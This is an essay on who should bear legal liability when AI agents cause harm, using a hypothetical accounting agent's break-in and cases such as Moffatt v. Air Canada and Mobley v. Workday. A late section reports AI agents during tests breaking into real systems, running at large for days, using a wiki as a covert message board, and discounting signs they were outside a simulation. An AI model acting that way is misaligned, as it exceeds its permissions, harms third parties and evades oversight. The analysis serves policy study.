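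Under the English position, a firm can reduce its liability by giving its agents more autonomy, because it has to pay for break-ins its accountants order but usually not for those its agents commit unprompted. Buterin wants the opposite incentive. To push customers towards mecha suits, the law would have to make them strictly liable for their agents, roughly as employers are for their staff. Li and colleagues would usually hold users liable only for fault, since users can do little to make an autonomous system safer. But a business can choose an agent that asks permission before entering a new system, or use no agent at all. Strict liability affects that choice, just as it affects whether a driver takes a trip, so there is a good case for applying it to businesses that let agents run unsupervised.

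Such a rule would need to hold liable whoever made the choice, who may not be the person nearest the machine. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching streamed video, and found no basis for charging the company. The driver was careless, but Uber had decided to put the car on the road.

### Users who are poor or anonymous

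Even strict liability has little effect on a user who can't pay, like the accounting firm with only $1 million to lose. Buterin acknowledges that users may be anonymous, or individuals without much money, leaving nobody who could pay for a catastrophe. But he argues that even if some users are too small to hold liable, "the average customer of an AI developer is not", so developers would still want to build products that protect their customers from large claims.

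The average chatbot user by headcount is probably a private person of modest means. The reply makes more sense if "average" is weighted by spending, which is what matters to a company deciding what to build. The argument then works well for faults that affect every customer. If large firms refuse to buy an agent that breaks into computers, the software company will fix the agent, and small firms will get the fixed version too. People who represent themselves in court similarly benefit when law firms insist on accurate citations.

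User liability works badly when the harmful user wants something different from the average customer. A large accounting firm will pay for protection against its own agent's mistakes, but it gains nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital, because it would never be liable for that attack. It may even prefer a model without the safeguard if the safeguard sometimes blocks legitimate work. If only users are liable, hardly any customer has a reason to pay for protection against other people's crimes. A similar problem arises when users can change the settings, since a firm with little to lose can switch off the approval step that a wealthy firm insisted on. Someone who downloads an open-weight model anonymously may not be a customer at all.

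An economic analysis by Hay and Spier (2005), summarised by De Chiara and colleagues, supports making users solely liable if they have enough money and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If users have too little money, the analysis gives some support to having the seller pay the shortfall, which is the compromise suggested for deliberate misuse. Buterin ends up close to this position. He accepts that the objection is "still a valid argument" and that somebody in the chain with enough resources must have a reason to take care. He adds that deployers and developers are easy to find and strongly influence how safe a model is.

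## When the deployer pays

In the accounting example, the deployer is the software company that built and sells the agent. It neither trained the model nor chose the task, so it can look like the least responsible of the three. Buterin still finds deployer liability reasonable, and he justifies it with a proposed "tax" on control. Under this proposal, people may build things they don't control, but those who keep control of what they build must use part of that control (he suggests a fifth) for purposes that society sets.

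### What a deployer controls

A language model by itself only produces text. When an agent opens a file or logs in to a computer, the model writes a command and the software around it carries it out. In the example, that software belongs to the software company, which can check every command before it runs. The company can give the agent only the passwords for the client's accounts, block connections to unfamiliar computers, or hold certain commands until an employee approves them. These limits do not depend on the model behaving well, though they can fail, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

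The deployer also writes the standing instructions that the model reads before each customer's request. The software company could tell the agent in them never to enter another firm's systems. Instructions cost less than permissions but are weaker, since models do not always follow them.

The deployer's logs let it see problems across all its customers. If each of 1,000 customers has a 2 percent yearly chance of a break-in, one accounting firm can expect a break-in every 50 years, while the software company can expect to see about 20 a year. The laboratory handles even more requests, but it doesn't know which systems each accounting firm has permission to enter. Once the software company notices a problem, it can suspend one customer or switch off one feature for everybody. If the laboratory cut off the software company, all 1,000 customers would lose the agent.

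These powers explain why the limits on access had the largest net gain of the three precautions in the accounting example. The main arguments for making the deployer pay are that it has these powers and that victims can usually find it. Neither argument applies when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, because there is no deployer.

Liability based on control rewards companies for having less of it. The software company could stop keeping logs, leave every setting to its customers and then argue that it controlled nothing. Courts can prevent this by asking what a deployer could reasonably have controlled. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may regard an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and take it as a sign of inadequate safeguards.

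### Businesses that speak through a chatbot

Permissions do little to prevent wrong answers, because there is no command to block. The best-known ruling on deployer liability concerns a wrong answer.

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week of the first booking, and spent months trying to get a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

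In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot (Rivers, 2024). Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an inaccurate statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

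Air Canada had told Rivers nothing about how its chatbot worked, and he found the airline careless without examining how anyone had built or tested the chatbot. Negligence applied this way comes close to strict liability for false statements. But a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one doesn't settle whether suitable contract terms would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its terms without producing them.

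Two German courts reached similar results in 2026. In May, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had given its two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the court ordered the clinic to stop, though the judgment was not yet final in early June. On 9 June, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did so. Unlike Moffatt, the publishers were third parties. The court regarded the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users could check the sources.

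These decisions avoid the difficulty over vicarious liability that the UK panel found in English law, because if the chatbot's words are the business's own, a court doesn't have to decide whether software can be an employee. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, would go further and treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. In a longer chain, that principle could point to more than one company, since the software company provides the agent and the accounting firm sets it to work. A break-in is also harder to describe as the software company's own act than a sentence on its website is. The supplier would probably do better to argue that the company had been careless about permissions.

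Disputes over AI agents' actions, rather than their statements, have begun to reach the courts. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over allegedly unauthorized purchases by its Comet browser agent.

### A supplier of hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a deployer is liable to people who never chose to deal with it. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. The employers are the users, and the applicants are third parties.

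Derek Mobley is an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer or employment agency covered by the federal discrimination statutes. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers give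 it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether it does that job with people or with software.

Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who use the tool don't know it does this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable.

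She excluded makers of software that takes no part in the decision. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out staff over 40, for example, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. This distinction fits Buterin's hopes fairly well, because a deployer runs less risk with a product that does only what its users specify than with one that makes choices for them. But the ruling interprets discrimination statutes and would not directly help a supplier whose computers an AI agent has broken into.

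Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday wanted these results. She let him proceed on disparate impact, a theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if no one intended it to. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers. If the claims succeed, Workday is directly liable for its own part in the screening. In July she refused to let the company immediately appeal a separate ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

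No court has found that the software discriminates. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools consider only job qualifications and make no hiring decisions. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim since Lin provisionally let it proceed as a group action in May 2025. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to undo that decision and to refuse further class claims that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, because each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature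 as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

If that comparison holds up, it weakens the case that the software caused the rejections, though similar complaints don't show that rejection rates were equal. Applicants can hardly find out for themselves whether a program scored them, because any records would be with Workday and its customers. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline. If courts drew a similar inference against deployers that fail to keep basic logs, those deployers would no longer benefit from the missing records.

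### Terms of use, indemnities and caps

Deployers use three kinds of contract term to shift losses to others. In their terms of use, they forbid certain uses and tell customers to check the results. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as those from a lawsuit. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Goryachev cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees.

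Suppose the accounting firm pays the software company $40,000 a year, the software company pays the laboratory $3 million a year, and both contracts cap liability at one year's fees. If the supplier wins $10 million from the accounting firm, the firm can recover only $40,000 of it from the software company.

If the supplier sues the software company instead, the $40,000 cap doesn't apply, because the supplier never agreed to it. The software company owes the full $10 million. It can recover at most $3 million from the laboratory and, if the accounting firm agreed to indemnify it, at most the $1 million that the firm owns, so it still has to pay at least $6 million itself. Indemnities can also fail to cover the loss. Enterprise DNA, a technology company, warns that vendors write them for specific scenarios, which may not be the ones their customers most need covered.

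Caps also weaken the argument that bargaining will produce safety. If all 1,000 customers buy their agents from this software company, they will suffer about 20 break-ins a year without the laboratory's training fix and 15 with it. The fix would cost $5 million once and prevent $50 million of harm a year. But one break-in is enough for the laboratory to reach its $3 million cap, so the laboratory saves nothing by making the fix as long as only the software company can claim against it.

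Terms work better against users, who did accept them, but not always. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, applies the doctrine of apparent authority to chatbots. Under this doctrine, a chatbot's authority depends on what the business led customers to believe it could do, not on what its scripts allowed. A reasonable customer may therefore be able to hold a business to a discount that its chatbot had no permission to offer. A restriction protects the business better if customers can see it than if it is hidden in the chatbot's instructions.

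### Deployers that change the model, resell it or cannot see inside it

Some deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The software company might do this to reduce bookkeeping errors and accidentally weaken the training that kept the model from breaking into computers. It should then be liable as a developer for the new fault, since the laboratory never saw the altered model. One way to trace the fault is to test whether the original model does the same thing in the same situation. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, for which American law holds makers liable however careful they were. If courts agreed, a deployer that fine-tuned on poor data could not defend itself with its testing record.

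A company that merely resells access passes on requests and answers without changing the model. Lin thought an email provider would not be an employer's agent just because the employer sent rejections through it, and Schneier notes that phone companies are not liable for what callers say. The analogy is imperfect because a reseller is paid for words that a model has generated, whereas callers choose their own. The reseller also knows who its customers are and can cut them off. It seems fair to make the reseller pay if it ignores warnings about a customer, and otherwise to let victims pursue the developer. If the courts cannot reach the developer, there is a case for holding the reseller liable anyway, since it chose to put that model on the market.

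Between these extremes are deployers that add tools and instructions to a model they cannot inspect. They can still restrict what it does. For example, blocking its access to unfamiliar computers works even if nobody knows why it would try to enter them. Testing is less dependable, because a company that tests 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000.

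Small app companies object that this makes them liable for risks they cannot see. Their trade body, ACT | The App Association, wants responsibility to depend on what each company knows and how much it can reduce the risk. On that principle, a small company should not have to pay for a rare fault in an AI lab's model.

The usual reply is that app companies can ask laboratories for test results and indemnities, and buy elsewhere if a laboratory refuses. They can also offer a less risky product, such as an app that drafts invoices but can't enter anyone's network. But a company that spends $20,000 a year with a laboratory has little hope of changing the laboratory's standard contract, and a cap set at 12 months' fees would limit its claim to that $20,000. Switching suppliers helps only if the company can tell which model is safer.

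The complaint is therefore a good reason to give small deployers a better claim against laboratories for faults the deployers could not have found. Legislators could do this by restricting the liability caps in laboratories' standard contracts, which would take nothing away from victims. The complaint is a weak argument for exempting small deployers from liability, because they still decide what their agents may do and an exemption would leave victims with one fewer party to sue.

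## When the developer pays

Stronger legal claims against developers would put pressure on the only company that can correct a model for everyone who uses it, which is usually also the one with the most money. Buterin cautioned that the link between how a developer builds a model and what people later do with it is often unclear. This makes a claim harder to prove in court, and how much harder depends on whether the victim sues for negligence, a defective product or a dangerous activity.

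### Proving that a laboratory was careless

To win a negligence case, the supplier must show that the laboratory was careless, that its carelessness caused the break-in, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable.

The developer holds most of the evidence about whether it took care. American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, so the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, goes too far in calling proof of negligence an "impossible burden" for victims who cannot see how a company trained its model. But documents help only if the developer ran tests and kept the results. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, urged senators at a September hearing to require companies to preserve their agents' "chain of thought",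 the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

A jury also needs a standard to judge the records against. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, observes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that lawyers have struggled to say what reasonable care means for software developers. Courts can look to an industry's own safety standards, as Lawfare notes, but a young industry has few settled ones.

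Even if the supplier proves that a careful laboratory would have made the training fix, the supplier may still lose on causation. Civil courts generally require a victim to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. This can be hard to prove, as the figures from the accounting example show.

| Missing precaution | Yearly chance of a break-in without it | Yearly chance with it | Share of break-ins it would have prevented |
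|---|---|---|---|
| User's checks | 2% | 1.2% | 40% |
| Deployer's limits on access | 2% | 0.8% | 60% |
| Developer's training fix | 2% | 1.5% | 25% |

Only the deployer's limits would have prevented more than half of the break-ins. If the supplier has no evidence beyond these averages, the laboratory can admit that it was careless but argue that the break-in would probably have happened anyway. It could then skip a very good safety investment every year and never pay damages. The supplier might do better by rerunning the agent's task on a retrained model to see whether that model also breaks in. Some courts have relaxed the rule in medical cases and compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but it is uncertain whether they would do so for software.

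If an accountant orders the break-in, the laboratory will argue that his crime, not its own carelessness, legally caused the loss. Courts often accept this argument unless the defendant should have guarded against the crime. A laboratory that tests its models for hacking ability will struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, so its own safety tests can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and considers liability without regulation "in certain respects perverse" for that reason.

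The supplier's claim also depends on what it lost. If the agent wiped the supplier's servers, the supplier has a fairly ordinary claim for damaged property. If the agent only copied the invoices and customers left when they heard about it, the loss is purely financial. Courts are wary of such claims because one accident can cause financial losses for a great many people. Ramakrishnan proposes an exception for cases where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, and a break-in is an obvious candidate. The exception would cover both emotional and economic injury.

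### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability depends on what the laboratory sold rather than what it did. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes defects in a product's design, its manufacturing and the information that comes with it, but none of these categories fits a trained model easily.

A manufacturing defect is usually a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle. Every copy of a model is identical, so if one copy tends to break into computers, they all do. Herbosch suggests counting poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help victims but require courts to broaden the category. Warnings help even less, because the supplier never reads the documents that come with somebody else's agent.

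That leaves design. Ball points out that since 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. In practice, this test is close to negligence. Victims often have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For a model, that may mean showing that different training would have worked, and few victims can afford to train a model to prove it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a chatbot that keeps learning after its release may be safe at launch but become harmful later, so a court has no fixed design to examine.

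*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense emotional bond with one of the characters, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed.

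Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech, but she declined to accept that so early in the case. Her distinction is easier to draw for an age check than for a chatbot's personality, which is both a design choice and a way of speaking. It would also be easier to draw for the accounting agent's break-in, which is an action rather than an expression of ideas.

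The court decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so there will be no verdict on whether the app was defective or caused the death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raised similar questions in a California state court, which matters because state courts have the final say on product liability. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI was liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. This defense relies on the user's intervening act, and it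 is weaker here than in the case of the criminal accountant. A vulnerable teenager who confides in a chatbot is a foreseeable user, and a duty to protect such users would mean little if their vulnerability excused the company.

Both cases concern people who used the chatbot themselves, and in *Raine* one company was both developer and deployer. A developer's liability is harder to settle when it sells its model to another business. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would treat even AI components inside larger systems as products, according to the National Law Review.

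### A model inside someone else's product

Under the component-supplier doctrine in American law, the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product if the part itself was defective. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in fitting a sound part into the product and the combination was defective. Otherwise, responsibility stays with the company that designed the whole product, because a firm that makes bolts cannot become an expert in every machine that contains them.

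The history of Teflon jaw implants shows how the rule works and where it falls short. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that made the implants. When the implants broke down inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont, because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. That left the patients with a claim against a bankrupt company. But defending lawsuits is expensive even when the company wins, and some suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. Congress gave these suppliers extra protection from such lawsuits in 1998.

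How the rule applies to a general-purpose model depends on the fault. If the laboratory's model breaks into computers whenever something blocks its task, it has the same fault in a travel agent's software as in an accountant's, and the supplier could reasonably call the model itself defective. If the model is merely bad at bookkeeping, it resembles sound Teflon in an unsuitable implant, and the software company should be liable for choosing it.

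Many faults will lie between these two. Persistence, for example, is useful in an agent that a company uses to test its own security, but dangerous in one that has a client's passwords. The laboratory will argue that its model was sound and that the software company should have restricted it. This argument has some force if the laboratory warned its customers about the behaviour, but much less if they could not have found out, because a deployer cannot examine a model the way an implant maker can examine a piece of plastic.

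The doctrine also discourages a laboratory from helping the software company design its agent. That help may make the agent safer, but it also makes the laboratory easier to sue. In *Garcia*, Conway let the claim against Google as a component maker proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute would remove most of the uncertainty by treating the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) as its manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered it. According to the institute's summary, the alteration would also have to be unforeseeable, and contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses would be void. This would deal with the caps that small app companies complain about. But a laboratory that sells fine-tuning as a service could foresee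 most alterations, so it could have to pay for faults its customers introduced.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, an injured person would not have to prove that the developer was careless or its product defective. Gabriel Weil would apply this rule to advanced AI. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* reports that he puts developing such systems in the same category as keeping wild animals. His case is strongest where nobody knows how to make a system safe. If no reasonable precaution would have stopped an agent from breaking in, a court would have no grounds to find the developer negligent, even though the developer chose to release a system it could not fully control. Weil accepts that courts would have to extend existing doctrine considerably. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University,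 told the Senate hearing that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

Even if courts accepted Weil's argument, they would not hold laboratories strictly liable for every harm. The harm has to result from the danger that made the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck full of explosives runs over a pedestrian without exploding, strict liability does not apply. Similarly, a court that considered frontier AI dangerous because it might escape control would probably not apply strict liability to harm from an invented legal citation. The doctrine also covers only physical injury and property damage, so a supplier with a purely financial loss would face the same obstacle as before.

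Ramakrishnan prefers a modified form of negligence, mainly because a useful model benefits many people who never pay the laboratory. Suppose a laboratory expects to earn $80 million from a new model, other people will gain $150 million that it cannot collect, and the model will do $100 million of harm however careful the laboratory is. Society gains $130 million from the release. Under strict liability, the laboratory would not release the model because it would lose $20 million, whereas under negligence it would. But if other people gained only $10 million, the release would cost society $10 million, and negligence would still permit it.

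The choice of rule therefore depends on the size of benefits that nobody can measure well. This way of choosing also leaves out who bears the $100 million. Under negligence, the victims do, even when everyone else is better off. A government that wants more AI than the market provides could subsidise it from taxes, which seems fairer than leaving the loss with whoever an agent happens to harm.

Ramakrishnan does reduce the burden on victims in another way. Product liability already has a "malfunction" rule for products that fail in ways sound ones do not. If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the driver need not identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would apply this rule to negligence, so that a victim could get to a jury by showing that the model did something close to a crime or an intentional wrong. The supplier could use the break-in itself as that evidence. The laboratory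 could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

For agents that go wrong on their own, this brings the two positions fairly close. They still differ when the laboratory was careful. In those cases strict liability looks better because of its effect on prices and on how much people use agents. Strict liability also gives a laboratory more reason to look for dangers, since the laboratory pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. Under negligence, finding a danger creates evidence of what the laboratory should have fixed. Even under strict liability, a laboratory has a reason to keep quiet about harm that nobody has traced to its model.

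Negligence seems the more sensible rule for deliberate misuse, because a laboratory often has no good safeguard to add against it. Under negligence, the laboratory is liable only if it failed to install safeguards that it should have installed.

### Ball's objection to both

Ball doubts that either rule would stay within its limits. He thinks American courts have gradually weakened earlier limits on liability, and he sees software as one of the few industries to have escaped this expansion. Software companies disclaim responsibility in their contracts, and most claims against them fail because the law mainly covers harm in the physical world. He credits this protection with much of the industry's growth, and notes that vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers have also had some protection from liability.

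As alternatives, Ball suggests that developers could follow industry safety practices in return for protection from lawsuits, or accept a central regulator in return for limits on liability. His more adventurous idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The AI company would give a florist generous cover and a hospital less, because the hospital's risks are greater. Companies that joined would be immune from tort claims but have to publish basic information about their models. Ball does not expect the scheme to deal with catastrophes, and he thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them.

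The main problem with Ball's proposal, as a reader commented below his essay, is that the hard cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties. But the supplier would lose its right to sue in return for terms that two other companies had agreed, and neither has much reason to be generous to a stranger. Legislators would have to set a minimum payment, and would then be deciding most of the questions that Ball wants to leave to the market.

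His examples are also awkward for anyone who supports liability as an alternative to licensing, because Congress limited lawsuits in industries where the state checked the product beforehand. American vaccine makers need government authorisation, and commercial rocket launches need a federal licence and usually insurance. Shielding AI companies without such checks would leave them with more freedom than either industry has.

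### Break-ins that nobody intended

Agents from several laboratories have now broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved 700 agents, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They were at large on the internet for four days, according to an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also turned a German wiki into a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government portal. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

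*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems. The models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

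A negligence claim over such a test is more promising than one over the accounting agent. The laboratory set up the test, so no customer's choices come between its conduct and the harm, and juries understand lapses such as connecting an agent to the internet by mistake. After the summer of 2026, laboratories also cannot plausibly claim that a break-in was unforeseeable. The remaining obstacle is that a company whose systems an agent entered may have suffered only a financial loss.

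Besides creating crimes, the main federal hacking statute lets victims sue for economic losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring their systems. But they can sue only if someone violated the statute, which requires a person who intended to enter the computer without permission. An American company's guilt normally has to come from an employee's state of mind, and none of OpenAI's employees meant the agents to attack Hugging Face.

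The hacking statute requires intent to gain access. Employees who went ahead knowing that an agent might escape would be reckless, which is not enough. Looking for intent in the model might not help either. Claude's instructions in Anthropic's tests described a simulation, so even a human in its place could have argued that he never meant to enter a real system. Weil therefore worries that nobody would be liable. He is right about hacking law, but a careless laboratory can still owe damages for negligence.

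One remedy, proposed in LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, is to treat AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties but no rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law, a finding that vicarious liability needs and currently lacks. But the court would still have to decide what the agent intended, and a laboratory's choice of instructions could easily confuse the evidence. It seems simpler to make a company liable for what its agents do, whatever anyone intended. The Hawley–Murphy bill moves part of the way toward this by targeting reckless design and deployment.

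### The CLAIM Act and New Jersey's A5607

Representative Trahan's proposal would go further by making developers liable to third parties even if they had taken reasonable care. She released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Under the act, the supplier would not need to prove that the laboratory should have made the training fix, or that the fix would probably have prevented the break-in. The supplier would mainly have to trace the break-in to the laboratory's model, which is much easier if the software company kept its logs.

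The draft has the same weakness as any rule aimed at a single company. If the laboratory alone pays, the software company has little reason of its own to limit what the agent can reach. A laboratory that runs its model on its own servers can fix this by making such limits a condition of access. It cannot do the same for a model that people have downloaded, so the rule would affect developers of open-weight models differently.

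New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would protect users instead. It would class chatbots as consumer products and give providers a duty to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care or did not supply the chatbot to the user directly. The bill covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and applies to developers and to businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available.

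Users could sue for their actual losses and legal costs. Violations of the bill's specific requirements, which include limits on the use of chat logs, could bring civil penalties of $5,000 each. An Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee, and it still had to pass both chambers. A competing New Jersey bill, A5090, sets a penalty of $20,000 per violation but gives companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm.

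Under A5607, families like the Raines would not have to argue over whether ChatGPT is a product, but they would still have to prove that it caused the injury. The duty is very broad. Taken literally, it does not require a defect, so a provider might have to pay when a user misapplies an accurate answer. It would also treat a shop that adds a chatbot to its website much like the laboratory that trained the model, even though the shop may have been unable to prevent the injury.

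## Dividing one loss among users, deployers and developers

If a law like New Jersey's makes a shop and a laboratory liable for the same injury, a court still has to decide how much each pays, which matters most when one of them is short of money.

Suppose a jury finds that all three companies in the accounting example were careless and that each lapse helped cause the break-in. The accounting firm never checked what its agent was doing, the software company let the agent connect to any computer, and the laboratory left out the training fix. The jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to the accounting firm, 50 percent to the software company and 30 percent to the laboratory. Their shares of the $10 million loss are $2 million, $5 million and $3 million, but the accounting firm has only $1 million in assets.

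### Several liability, joint liability and contribution

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The supplier collects $1 million from the accounting firm, $5 million from the software company and $3 million from the laboratory. It recovers $9 million and bears the remaining $1 million itself.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the supplier the whole $10 million, though the supplier cannot collect more than that in total. The supplier can demand everything from the software company, which can then claim contribution, meaning that a defendant that has paid more than its share recovers the excess from the others. The software company gets $3 million from the laboratory but only $1 million of the $2 million that the accounting firm owes. Some courts leave that shortfall with the defendant that paid the supplier. Others divide it among the solvent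 defendants in proportion to their fault, here 5 to 3, so the software company bears another $625,000 and the laboratory another $375,000.

| Rule | User pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1 million | $5 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Joint and several, shortfall stays with the deployer | $1 million | $6 million | $3 million | nothing |
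| Joint and several, shortfall split 5 to 3 | $1 million | $5.625 million | $3.375 million | nothing |

Most American states have cut back joint and several liability since the 1980s. California keeps it for economic losses but not for pain and suffering. Texas generally applies it only to defendants with more than 50 percent of the responsibility. The supplier could therefore collect the full $10 million from the software company in California but only $5 million in Texas.

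Opponents of joint liability object that it makes the richest defendant pay for other people's faults. If the software company were also poor, with only $2 million, the laboratory would pay $7 million for 30 percent of the fault. Under several liability, however, the supplier would lose $4 million despite not being at fault. The laboratory chose to do business with the software company and could have insisted that it carry insurance, while the supplier did not choose any of these companies. The case for joint liability is therefore strong when the victim is a third party.

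But joint liability applies only to defendants that are liable in the first place, which its critics tend to overlook. If the law requires negligence and the laboratory took reasonable care, the laboratory pays nothing, even if the user and the deployer cannot pay.

Contracts can change how the companies divide the loss. In the earlier example, the laboratory's contract capped what the software company could recover from it at $3 million. If that cap covers contribution claims, the laboratory pays $3 million instead of $3.375 million, and the software company's cost rises to $6 million.

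Settlements also change the division of the loss. If the laboratory settles with the supplier for $1 million before trial, some courts subtract that $1 million from what the others owe, which leaves $9 million. Other courts subtract the laboratory's 30 percent share, which leaves $7 million, and the supplier bears the $2 million shortfall from settling for less than that share.

### Two American bills and two European laws

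Legislators have answered the same questions about AI in different ways. Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal product liability law for AI systems. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, deals with hacking by agents. In Europe, the AI Act sets safety duties, and the revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation for people injured by defective products.

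| Law or bill | Who pays | On what standard | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and in some cases those who use or operate the system | Reasonable care, broken promises, or strict liability for dangerous defects | The claimant proves fault or a defect, and causation, but a court may infer a defect from the accident |
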